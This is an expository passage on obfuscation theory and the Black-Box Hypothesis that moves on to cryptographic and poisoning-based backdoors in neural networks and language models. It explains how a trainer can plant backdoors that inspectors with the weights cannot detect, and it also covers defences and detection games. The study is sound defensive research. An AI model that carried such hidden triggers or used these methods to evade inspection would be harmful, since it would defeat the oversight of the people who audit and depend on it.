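A password program stores an n-bit string v and returns 1 on input v and 0 on every other input. The four-token trigger is a password of this kind with about 62 bits. Suppose the builder picks v uniformly at random, and an inspector makes q queries and then names one string as the password. The inspector succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/2<sup>n</sup>, however much computing power they have.

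To see why, consider an inspector who makes no random choices. Until a query hits v, every answer is 0, so the inspector can write down all q queries in advance, along with the string they will name if all of them miss. They succeed only if v is among these q + 1 strings. A randomized inspector picks such a list at random, and no list contains v with probability greater than (q + 1)/2<sup>n</sup>. With three bits and two queries, the bound is 3/8.

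When some passwords are more likely than others, Bitansky and Canetti use the fact that q queries find the password with probability at most q times the probability of the most likely one. If a builder chooses among 2<sup>100</sup> strings but picks the most likely one with probability one in a million, a thousand queries succeed with probability at most one in a thousand, a far weaker guarantee than the password's length suggests.

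When the password v is legible in the code, a reader of the code succeeds every time without making any queries. This program fails the black-box and grey-box conditions. For example, a reader can report the first bit of v, so it always returns 1 if v begins with 1 and 0 otherwise. A simulator with polynomially many queries receives only zeros for almost every v, so it returns 1 about equally often in both cases. For some passwords, the reader's and the simulator's probabilities of returning 1 therefore differ by about ½ or more.

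Yet the legible program can pass the test for indistinguishability obfuscation. Bitansky and Canetti point out that the test becomes meaningless if every function in the class has only one standard program. No two different programs then compute the same function, so there are no pairs to compare, and an "obfuscator" that changes nothing passes the test.

A hashed password comes much closer to a virtual black box, but a plain hash still does not meet the definition. Someone who reads the code can report the first bit of the stored hash, which depends only on v, and a simulator with few queries cannot predict that bit. The reader has learned one fact about the password without finding the password itself. Constructions that meet the definition mix fresh random bits into each scrambled program, so the same password yields a different stored value every time. They also rely on strong assumptions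 about how hard certain mathematical problems are.

An efficient reader can recognise only polynomially many particular passwords, those it would try. The simulator for such a construction has this list built in and queries every string on it. If one is correct, the simulator has found v and can produce the scrambled program itself. Otherwise it scrambles a random password and runs the reader on that, and the reader's output hardly changes. For a single password, the black-box and grey-box conditions are equivalent.

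The next table gives the chance of finding a random n-bit password. The entry for T hashes assumes an ideal hash function, which helps only by letting an attacker test one guess at a time.

| How the code stores the password | q queries, no code | Code and time for T hashes | Code and unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibly | (q + 1)/2<sup>n</sup> | 1 | 1 |
| As a hash | (q + 1)/2<sup>n</sup> | about (T + 1)/2<sup>n</sup> | 1, if no other string has the same hash |

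The grey-box condition covers only efficient readers and gives unlimited computing to the simulator alone. The last column is therefore consistent with it, even though a reader with unlimited time gets the password from the hash and a simulator with unlimited time does not get it from queries.

### Several passwords and near-identical programs

The simulator's extra computing becomes useful when a reader has several scrambled passwords at once. Suppose each password is a variation on the one before. A reader who guesses the first can work out a new list of guesses for the second, and so on. A simulator has to make the same guesses, but it cannot store every possible list in advance, because with t passwords the number of strings it might need to guess grows like n<sup>t</sup>, which is more than polynomial if t increases with n.

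Bitansky and Canetti let a simulator with unlimited computing power compute each new list when it needs it, so it makes only polynomially many queries. They used this to prove that a known password obfuscator stays a virtual grey box for any polynomial number of passwords, under a strong version of the Decision Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption in number theory. They could give an efficient simulator, and so a virtual black box, only for a fixed number of passwords.

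Indistinguishability obfuscation does not guarantee that the code hides whether there is a password at all, because a password program and one that always returns 0 differ on one input. *On Virtual Grey Box Obfuscation for General Circuits* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) strengthens the guarantee to cover pairs of programs drawn at random so that, on any particular input, they have only a negligible chance of giving different outputs. This covers a program with a random password and one that always returns 0, because any particular input is the password with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>.

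They proved that an obfuscator satisfies this stronger condition exactly when it produces virtual grey boxes. They also obtained virtual grey boxes for all circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of their input, under an assumption about a cryptographic tool called graded encoding. If the assumption holds, a builder can obfuscate such a circuit so that its code reveals no more about whether it contains a random password than a polynomial number of queries would.

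### An advantage that no scrambling removes

For some functions, a reader can put the code to use without understanding it. Bitansky and Canetti adapted a construction by Barak's team to build a program with three secret n-bit strings, α, β and β′, and three modes:

- Mode 1 takes a string and returns β if the string is α. Otherwise it returns a blank.
- Mode 2 takes another program and a time limit. It runs that program on α and returns 1 if the result is β′ within the limit. Otherwise it returns a blank.
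- Mode 3 returns f(α) and f(β′), where f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output.

An inspector who has the code can test whether β equals β′. Fixing the mode at 1 yields a program that turns α into β. The inspector submits this program to mode 2, which returns 1 exactly when β = β′. The inspector never finds α, and the test works however thoroughly the builder has scrambled the code.

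An efficient inspector who can only make queries has no such program to submit. To get anything but blanks from modes 1 and 2, they would have to find α or write a program that turns α into β′, and either would amount to reversing f. An inspector with unlimited computing power can find β with two queries, by querying mode 3, reversing f to get α and β′, and then querying mode 1 at α. The code's advantage is therefore entirely computational, and the program is a virtual grey box without any scrambling.

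Barak and colleagues used families like this one to prove that some functions have no virtual black-box obfuscator. An efficient algorithm that reads any program for such a function can learn a fact that no efficient algorithm can learn through queries. Therefore, no general method can make code as uninformative as queries.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak's team also asked whether code helps answer questions about functions in general. Their model was Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1951 and which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about the function that the program computes. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever. A Boolean circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates with n input bits and one output bit, always finishes. An algorithm can answer any question about the circuit's function by computing all 2<sup>n</sup>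 outputs, so a version of the theorem for circuits has to concern how efficiently such questions can be answered.

That version is the Black-Box Hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, state it for properties of Boolean functions, which are behavioural facts by definition. The hypothesis is that if an efficient randomised algorithm can read any circuit and decide correctly, with probability at least 2/3, whether its function has some property, then another efficient randomised algorithm can decide the same property from queries, knowing only n and an upper bound on the circuit's size. The size bound keeps the comparison fair, because an algorithm that reads the circuit may take longer on larger circuits, and the algorithm with queries needs to know how much time it may use. The converse always holds, because whoever has the circuit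 can also make queries.

Some properties clearly fit the hypothesis. For example, two queries are enough to decide whether a function gives the same output on all zeros as on all ones. A harder case is whether the function returns 1 on at least one input, a problem called circuit satisfiability.

The password bound shows how many queries this problem takes. An algorithm that is right with probability 2/3 must answer "yes" with probability at most 1/3 on the all-zero function and at least 2/3 on a password check. If the password is random, q queries include it with probability at most q/2<sup>n</sup>, and otherwise the algorithm gets the same answers as from the all-zero function. So q/2<sup>n</sup> must be at least 1/3, which means about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> queries for n = 100. The size bound doesn't reduce this number, because a password check needs fewer than 2n gates.

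If the hypothesis is true, then P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Circuit satisfiability is in NP because one can check a proposed input by running the circuit. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could decide satisfiability from the circuit. By the hypothesis, an efficient algorithm could then also decide it from queries, which the calculation above rules out. Mahmoody and Wigderson (2012), in *Black Boxes, Incorporated*, describe the same contrast for formulas with k variables. Finding a satisfying assignment with queries takes time proportional to 2<sup>k</sup>, or about 2<sup>k/2</sup> on a quantum computer. Whether an efficient algorithm can find one when given the formula is the P versus NP question.

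Proving the hypothesis is therefore at least as hard as separating P from NP, and current techniques fall far short of that. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) notes that a natural route would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size, but that nobody has yet shown that any needs more than linear size.

### What a counterexample would give

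The hypothesis may well be false, and satisfiability would be a counterexample if someone found an efficient algorithm for it. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that this is essentially the only way for the hypothesis to fail. They prove part of the conjecture by turning certain counterexamples into algorithms for satisfiability.

Parity is the simplest case. An algorithm that could efficiently read a circuit and decide whether it returns 1 on an odd number of inputs would violate the hypothesis, because a single unqueried input leaves the parity undetermined. It would also solve satisfiability. A technique Valiant and Vazirani introduced in 1986 converts a circuit into a list of n circuits. If the original never returns 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If it does, then with probability at least ½ some circuit on the list returns 1 on exactly one input, and the algorithm detects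 that circuit by its odd parity.

To extend the argument, Impagliazzo and colleagues use sensitivity. A property is sensitive to an input x of a function f* if changing f*'s output at x alone changes whether the function has the property. Suppose the property is sensitive to s of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs, and f* has a fairly small circuit. To test whether a circuit C ever returns 1, their algorithm

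1. applies the Valiant–Vazirani step, so that C probably yields a circuit that returns 1 on just one input;
2. shifts that input to a random position;
3. combines the result with the circuit for f*, so that f*'s output flips at that position and nowhere else;
4. uses the supposed white-box algorithm to check whether the property has changed.

If C never returns 1, nothing flips and the property stays the same. If C returns 1 on some input, a single run detects it with probability at least ½ × s/2<sup>n</sup>. With n = 100 and s = 2<sup>90</sup>, that bound is 1 in 2,048, so a few thousand repetitions make detection likely. For much smaller s, a more efficient method is used to raise the success probability.

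The resulting theorem applies when s is exponential in n and f* has a circuit of subexponential size, meaning that the logarithm of the size grows more slowly than n. Circuits of subexponential size can then decide satisfiability for all circuits of subexponential size on n inputs. The theorem shows that the deciding circuits exist but not how to find them, because finding them would require being given a circuit for f* at each n.

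The conclusion is stronger for symmetric properties, which depend only on how many inputs give the output 1. Any nontrivial symmetric property changes when this count goes from k − 1 to k, for some k. Consider the function that returns 1 on only the first k inputs and the function that returns 1 on only the first k − 1. Both have small circuits, and at least one is sensitive to at least half of all inputs. Any symmetric counterexample therefore gives polynomial-size circuits for satisfiability.

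Another candidate is whether a smaller circuit could compute the same function. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that an efficient way to answer this would again yield an efficient algorithm for satisfiability. The proof uses an AND gate to combine the output of C with the output of a circuit that computes a random function on some new inputs. If C never returns 1, the combined circuit always returns 0, so a tiny circuit can replace it. If C returns 1 on some input, any replacement has to compute the random function, which almost certainly needs a large circuit.

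These results make a simple disproof of the hypothesis unlikely, but the argument does not cover the case where a property requires many queries even though none of the functions to which it is highly sensitive has a small circuit.

### Why the unobfuscatable functions do not refute it

The three-mode program does not by itself refute the Black-Box Hypothesis, even though its code reveals whether β = β′ and efficient queries do not. The hypothesis concerns algorithms that decide a property correctly for every circuit, but the reader's method has to work only on programs of this kind. On other circuits, there may be no β or β′ to compare, and the method may give different answers for two circuits that compute the same function.

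Extending the property to all functions by answering "no" outside the family would require an algorithm to recognise the family. Among other things, the algorithm would have to check that mode 1 returns a blank on all inputs but one, which is itself a kind of satisfiability problem. According to Impagliazzo and colleagues, Barak's team used unobfuscatable circuits to disprove a version of the hypothesis that allows such a restriction on the inputs (a promise), assuming that one-way functions exist. The unrestricted version remains open.

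The promise version is arguably closer to an auditor's situation, because an auditor usually knows the architecture and something about the training, and does not need a method that is correct for every possible circuit.

### Other kinds of code and weaker readers

In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) varied both the kind of code and the power of the algorithm that reads it. They proved that a circuit reading the code cannot decide any non-trivial property of general circuits if its number of layers stays fixed as its input grows, even if each gate can take any number of inputs and the circuit is somewhat larger than polynomial size.

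Their proof relies on the fact that readers of this kind cannot tell whether a long string y contains an odd number of ones. It takes two circuits, one with the property and one without, and builds a third that computes the parity of y, then behaves like the first circuit if the parity is odd and like the second if it is even. A reader of this kind that could decide whether the third circuit has the property could also determine the parity of y, so no such reader exists.

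Chapman and Williams found it counterintuitive that more powerful code is harder to analyse, but the readers in this result are too weak even to run the code. They cannot decide from a circuit whether it returns 1 on all zeros, a non-trivial property that one query would reveal. The result therefore has little bearing on an inspector with white-box access, who can run the network.

For some simpler kinds of program, Impagliazzo and colleagues could settle the question for efficient readers:

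| Kind of program | Reader | Can code beat queries by more than a polynomial factor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General circuits | efficient randomised algorithm | unknown | "no" would imply P ≠ NP |
| General circuits | circuit with a fixed number of layers | no | the reader can decide only trivial properties |
| Read-once branching programs | efficient randomised algorithm | yes | satisfiability is a search for a path |
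| Monotone read-once formulas | efficient randomised algorithm | no | about n² queries recover the formula |

A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests each input bit at most once along any route. The program returns 1 on some input exactly when a route leads from the start to an exit marked 1, and someone reading the code can find such a route quickly. An inspector limited to queries may need exponentially many to find such an input, because a password check is easy to write as one of these flowcharts. This exponential advantage of code over queries doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

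Monotone read-once formulas use only AND and OR gates and contain each variable once. An inspector can recover such a formula completely through queries, so reading the code saves only a polynomial amount of work. The same holds for any class of neural networks for which extraction provably succeeds in polynomial time, because an inspector with an exact copy of the function can use every efficient method of deciding behavioural facts from weights.

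### The satisfiability algorithms of October 2026

In 2017, Impagliazzo and colleagues considered what a counterexample to the Black-Box Hypothesis would imply for, among other things, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This 1999 conjecture concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses with three variables each can be satisfied. It holds that, for some constant ε > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs time at least 2<sup>εn</sup>, where n is the number of variables. A strong counterexample to the Black-Box Hypothesis would have refuted a version of the conjecture for circuits. At the time, this seemed good evidence that such counterexamples would be hard to find.

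OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. This bound also holds for formulas with any fixed number of variables per clause. The algorithms refute the version of the hypothesis for circuits too, so that consequence of a counterexample is no longer surprising.

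The 2017 theorem, however, has a stronger consequence than the new algorithms provide, because it concerns circuits and its running time depends on the number of inputs, even when there are far more gates. To apply the new algorithms to a circuit, one must first translate it into a formula, which adds a variable for each gate. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses a translation with at most n + 3g variables for n inputs and g gates. If the circuit has n² gates, the exponent is then roughly n²/√log n, much larger than the exponent of n for exhaustive search. A strong counterexample to the Black-Box Hypothesis would therefore still be a major advance on the 2026 algorithms.

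The new algorithms do not refute the hypothesis either, since they are far from polynomial. Brunner and colleagues argue that an older conjecture, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990, remains plausible. Under this conjecture, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2 to the power L<sup>1−ε</sup>, for any constant ε > 0. If the conjecture is true, reading a formula can reduce the exponent of the search only by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of L.

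### What the definitions leave out

The new algorithms also show that an asymptotic statement may imply little about programs of realistic size. In October 2026, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The threshold for its fastest version is 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, so that version tries every assignment on any formula that fits into a computer's memory.

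The definitions of obfuscation have the same limitation. They require a simulator to succeed only "once n is large enough", so an obfuscator could satisfy them and still fail for every program anyone has written. An evaluator inspects a network of one fixed size, and a theorem about unbounded sequences of programs does not establish how much that network's weights reveal.

Theorists also treat all polynomial running times as equivalent, which hides savings that matter in practice. Suppose someone can learn a fact about a program of size one million by reading its code in a million steps, while learning it from queries takes the square of that number, a trillion queries. At a thousand queries a second, that takes about 32 years. Under the definitions in this section, the code still gives no advantage. The definitions also give white-box access no advantage over the extraction attack on the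 eight-layer digit network, even though someone with that access could have read the weights from a file.

Gradients are another example, because a single gradient calculation replaces one query per input component. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the saving is a factor of about 150,000. That may determine whether a search through many images is feasible, but the factor grows only in proportion to input size, so it does not count in the theory.

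Finally, the theory concerns the programs that are hardest to query or to read. The query bounds come from functions that differ at a single hidden point, and the results on obfuscation assume a builder who scrambles the code on purpose. Developers usually don't try to make a network's weights unreadable. An inspector may also accept a method that sometimes fails, whereas the Black-Box Hypothesis applies only to algorithms that are reliable on every circuit. Even if the hypothesis is true, there could be an efficient way of reading weights that finds a hidden behaviour in 95 per cent of the networks that developers train, when no feasible number of queries would find it in any of them.

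## Backdoors that remain hidden from a reader of the weights

People can usually tell that a program is obfuscated even if they can't understand it. Obfuscation in a neural network would be suspicious in itself, because ordinary training does not produce obfuscated password checks. A builder who wants to hide a backdoor from an inspector with the weights therefore has to make the weights look like the result of honest training. Cryptographers have proved that this is possible for certain networks.

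### Two definitions of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a network that decides loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the network's decision on any application by changing a few minor details. A trigger here is a small change that the key's holder can make to any input.

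The definitions compare the firm's training procedure with an honest one. Both use random numbers, so each can produce many different networks. Let h be a network from the honest procedure and h′ a network from the firm's. An inspector's algorithm A examines one of them and returns 1 if it finds signs of a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient A satisfies

|Pr(A(h) = 1) − Pr(A(h′) = 1)| ≤ ν(n)

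Here n is a security parameter that grows with the problem size, and ν is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if the condition holds for every efficient A that can only make queries. It is *white-box undetectable* if the condition still holds when A receives the architecture and all the weights.

A virtual black box must hide everything that queries would not reveal. White-box undetectability is a weaker requirement, because the reader may learn a great deal about the network as long as none of it shows which procedure produced it. The guarantee is also relative to the honest procedure, since weights that look normal for one way of training may look very odd for another.

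### A signature check that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can carry a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can attach a valid signature to any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even given many valid signatures on other messages.

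The backdoored network differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Having the weights does not help anyone forge a signature, so even an inspector who has them cannot efficiently find an input on which the two networks differ. Seeing examples of backdoored inputs does not help anyone make new ones either, a property called non-replicability.

The weights may still show that the network checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to conceal. Much as with the hashed trigger, the reader can then see the check but cannot satisfy it. White-box access can therefore reveal whether this backdoor exists when no feasible number of queries would.

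### Random features that an efficient reader cannot tell apart

Their second result removes that advantage for a simple type of network. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest firm follows this training algorithm exactly on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers.

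The tampered numbers contain a faint regular pattern along one secret direction in the space of inputs. They bunch at even intervals along that direction and look like ordinary Gaussian numbers in every perpendicular direction. Distinguishing them from genuine numbers is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers assumes that no such algorithm exists. Under that assumption, the backdoor is white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

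The firm could therefore give a client cryptographic proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data and still deliver a backdoored network, unless the client also had assurance about the random numbers. The result also limits tests of robustness. Suppose an honest procedure of this type always produced networks in which small changes to the input could never reverse a decision. No efficient test could distinguish these networks from ones in which every input has a small change that reverses the decision.

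A reader with unlimited computing time could find the pattern by trying every direction, so this backdoor is hidden only computationally. The trigger is also the same shift for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference on other inputs.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an efficient algorithm without the key can find adversarial inputs stronger than those the key provides. The theorem guarantees that the tampering stays hidden, but the key does not give the firm an ability that other readers of the weights lack.

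### The 2026 implementation

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation of the random-feature backdoor in standard scientific software. The main test used inputs of 64 numbers and 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored network classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, against 68.4 per cent for a clean one. The real key reversed 86.9 per cent of the backdoored network's decisions, while a random key reversed 48.9 per cent, about what chance would give. Correcting a poorly chosen parameter raised the real key's rate to 99.8–99.9 per cent.

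They then compared the backdoored network with a clean one in six ways, three based on the weights and three on behaviour. None showed a significant difference. Further tests on other configurations, with up to 128 inputs, gave the same result.

These tests are much weaker evidence than a proof, because the definition covers every efficient algorithm and the tests are only six general-purpose statistical comparisons. Collins and colleagues also applied the comparisons to two clean networks and again found no difference. This suggests that the comparisons seldom give false positives, but they could still miss a backdoor that a better test would find. The secret pattern covered at most 40 coordinates, and nobody has shown that the underlying problem is hard at that size. The implementation still shows that the mechanism works and can be built without specialised cryptographic software.

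### Language models and the cost of obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks from any training procedure, provided the developer puts every network, including the clean ones, through an indistinguishability obfuscator before release. For language models, the trigger is a message hidden in a prompt that reads normally.

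Indistinguishability obfuscation alone is not guaranteed to hide whether a program contains a password check, so the proof also needs a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256, and a program's hidden check succeeds only if the generator's output equals a stored 256-bit value.

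If the stored value is truly random, the chance that the generator maps some 128-bit string to it is at most 2<sup>−128</sup>. The check then almost certainly never succeeds, so the program computes the same function as one with no check, and the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable to an efficient reader. If the stored value came from the generator, the check can succeed, but an efficient reader cannot tell that value from a random one. An efficient reader therefore cannot tell a program with a working backdoor from a clean one.

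Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues judge that such methods remain far from practical. An equally important limitation is that clean networks must also be obfuscated. If a developer normally releases ordinary weights, an obfuscated network stands out, and the theorem does not apply.

### A backdoor hidden from readers with unlimited computing

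Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the reader's computing power. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three constraints:

- **A random, compressing first layer.** It turns n input numbers into m numbers, with m much smaller than n. Its weights are independent Gaussian numbers, and training leaves them unchanged.
- **Later layers that roughly preserve distances.** If g is the function that these layers compute, there are positive constants α and β such that α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
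- **Whole-number inputs from a bounded range**, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The key to this backdoor is a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. Adding it to any input barely changes the output, so whoever holds the key can produce pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues call these colliding inputs. In a system that compares images by their outputs, the key's holder could use them to make an altered image pass as a match.

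The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let ε be this distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored networks. If a network is equally likely to be either, no inspector can correctly guess whether someone planted the pattern with probability above ½ + ε/2, however much computing they use. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that ε is at most of order √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors.

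A simple test, adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, comes close to this limit. If an image has n = 1,000,000 pixel values and the first layer reduces it to m = 1,000 numbers, that layer has a billion weights. In a clean network, their squares add up to about a billion, with a standard deviation of √(2mn), or about 45,000. The planted pattern lowers the expected total by about m, or 1,000, because each row of weights has almost no component in the secret direction. An inspector who guesses from this total is right about 50.4 per cent of the time.

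A reader can combine evidence from many networks supplied by one trainer. With 8,000 independently made networks of this size, either all clean or all backdoored, the same test would be right about 84 per cent of the time. This backdoor is detectable by the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues, because √(m/n) is small but not negligible. The random-feature backdoor meets their stricter standard for undetectability, but only against computationally efficient readers.

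Planting a backdoor leaves so little trace because clean networks already contain similar patterns. There are 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of +1s and −1s, and a random first layer almost certainly sends some of them to within about √n/2<sup>n/m</sup> of zero. An inspector with unlimited time could list all the patterns that land this close for any network and still not know whether someone had chosen one in advance, because the weights do not show how they came about, as in the earlier example of one unit and three training histories.

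**The colliding inputs.** These are a different matter, because the weights determine them completely. A reader with unlimited time could find them by trying every pattern, and two queries are enough to confirm a pair. The difficulty is purely computational. Bogdanov and colleagues measure it by the backdoor's strength, the smallest output distance that an efficient reader of the weights can achieve divided by the largest that the key's holder ever gets. Assuming that standard lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least of order

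2<sup>n/m</sup> / (√(nm) × distortion)

apart from slowly growing factors. In the example, 2<sup>n/m</sup> is 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, and √(nm) is about 32,000. Even with a distortion of ten billion, the strength exceeds 10<sup>280</sup>.

White-box access therefore fails in two ways here. The weights contain almost no information about whether a backdoor was planted, and although they fully determine the colliding inputs, no efficient algorithm can find those inputs from the weights.

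Even if a reader of the weights can't detect the backdoor, the trainer can prove that they planted it by revealing the secret pattern, which anyone can check with two queries. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this as proof of ownership. A client can prevent the backdoor by supplying the random numbers for the first layer, since the backdoored procedure differs from the honest one only in those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed the same safeguard for random features, along with protocols in which several parties generate the numbers jointly.

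Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduces n = 784 pixels to m = 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output reached about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. But the theorem guarantees little at this size, because √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2<sup>n/m</sup> is about 8, far less than √(nm), which is 448.

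In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted pattern gave an output of length around 10<sup>−10</sup>. The best of three search algorithms reached output lengths between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. The planted patterns gave outputs much closer to zero than a clean layer is likely to allow, so a reader with unlimited time could detect them. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient readers could not detect them, but they have no proof.

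The four guarantees differ both in whom they exclude and in what they assume.

| Backdoor | Honest networks it resembles | Inspectors who cannot detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any network, judged by queries | efficient, with queries only | one-way functions exist |
| Random features | networks with one random hidden layer | efficient, with the weights | lattice problems are hard |
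| Obfuscated network | networks that the developer always obfuscates | efficient, with the weights | indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Compressing first layer | networks that meet the three constraints | all, apart from an advantage of order √(m/n) | none for detection; hard lattice problems for the colliding inputs |

### Backdoors installed through poisoned labels

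All these builders control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers could only poison the training data, that is, slip doctored examples into it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who manipulates only the labels of such examples cannot get the protection that cryptography gives these builders.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs according to V, and the training procedure receives no other information about V. Define a function h that runs the trained network on an input x and returns 1 if the planted response appears and 0 otherwise.

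The lemma observes that h is a learned copy of V. An efficient procedure produced it from labelled examples, and it predicts V on new inputs, which is exactly what a learning algorithm does. If the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, then h is wrong with probability

ε₁ × Pr(V = 1) + ε₀ × Pr(V = 0)

With triggers making up half the inputs, ε₁ = 0.10 and ε₀ = 0.04, the error is 7 per cent.

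An attacker therefore cannot install a rule through labels if no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. This excludes rules as hard to learn as those in cryptography. If the attacker succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the attacker's training procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. Both results still hold if the rule has a secret key, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

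Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each position had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples. The table shows the range of scores across the four models with 10,000 trigger examples, where 0.5 is chance.

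| Trigger rule | Attacker, new inputs | Attacker, training inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attackers' models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. The easy rule also had a secret key, but secrecy alone did not protect it. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to make the hard rule cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that the usual gradient-based training fails on the hard rule, whether the attacker or the defender uses it.

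Another experiment used up to ten secret strings, and a text was a trigger only if it contained all of them. Kaneko increased the number of examples in steps (30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000) until the attacker's and the defender's error had each fallen to 5 per cent. The typical numbers of examples they needed were never more than one step apart. Three attacks from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. Attackers averaged between 0.79 and 0.90, and defenders were within 0.02 of them.

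The defender in these comparisons starts with labelled examples of triggers, which are usually the hardest to get. For the four-token trigger, a single labelled example would give the answer, and the lemma does not help find one. Kaneko also tried labels obtained with an existing trigger-recovery method. These worked as well as true labels for one or two secret strings, but with ten strings most runs never reached the target.

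Kaneko states explicitly that reconstructing a trigger rule is not the same as detecting that a network has a backdoor. The defender in the lemma uses only the training procedure and the labelled examples, not the backdoored weights. A defender who has the network and can recognise the planted response can already test a given input by running the network on it. The lemma is most useful for what it rules out, and it does not conflict with the earlier theorems because, as Kaneko notes, every known cryptographic backdoor enters by another route, such as the weights themselves or the randomness of training.

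### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A user may not need to know whether a network has a backdoor, as long as they can recognise a trigger before acting on the network's answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some known class.
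2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description. A class is *defendable* with a given confidence if some defender wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored functions interchangeable, and no defender could then do better than guess.

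For defenders with unlimited computing, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Functions of the form "1 if x is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because none of them can answer 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

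max(½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the constants in their proof give a confidence of at least 98.5 per cent.

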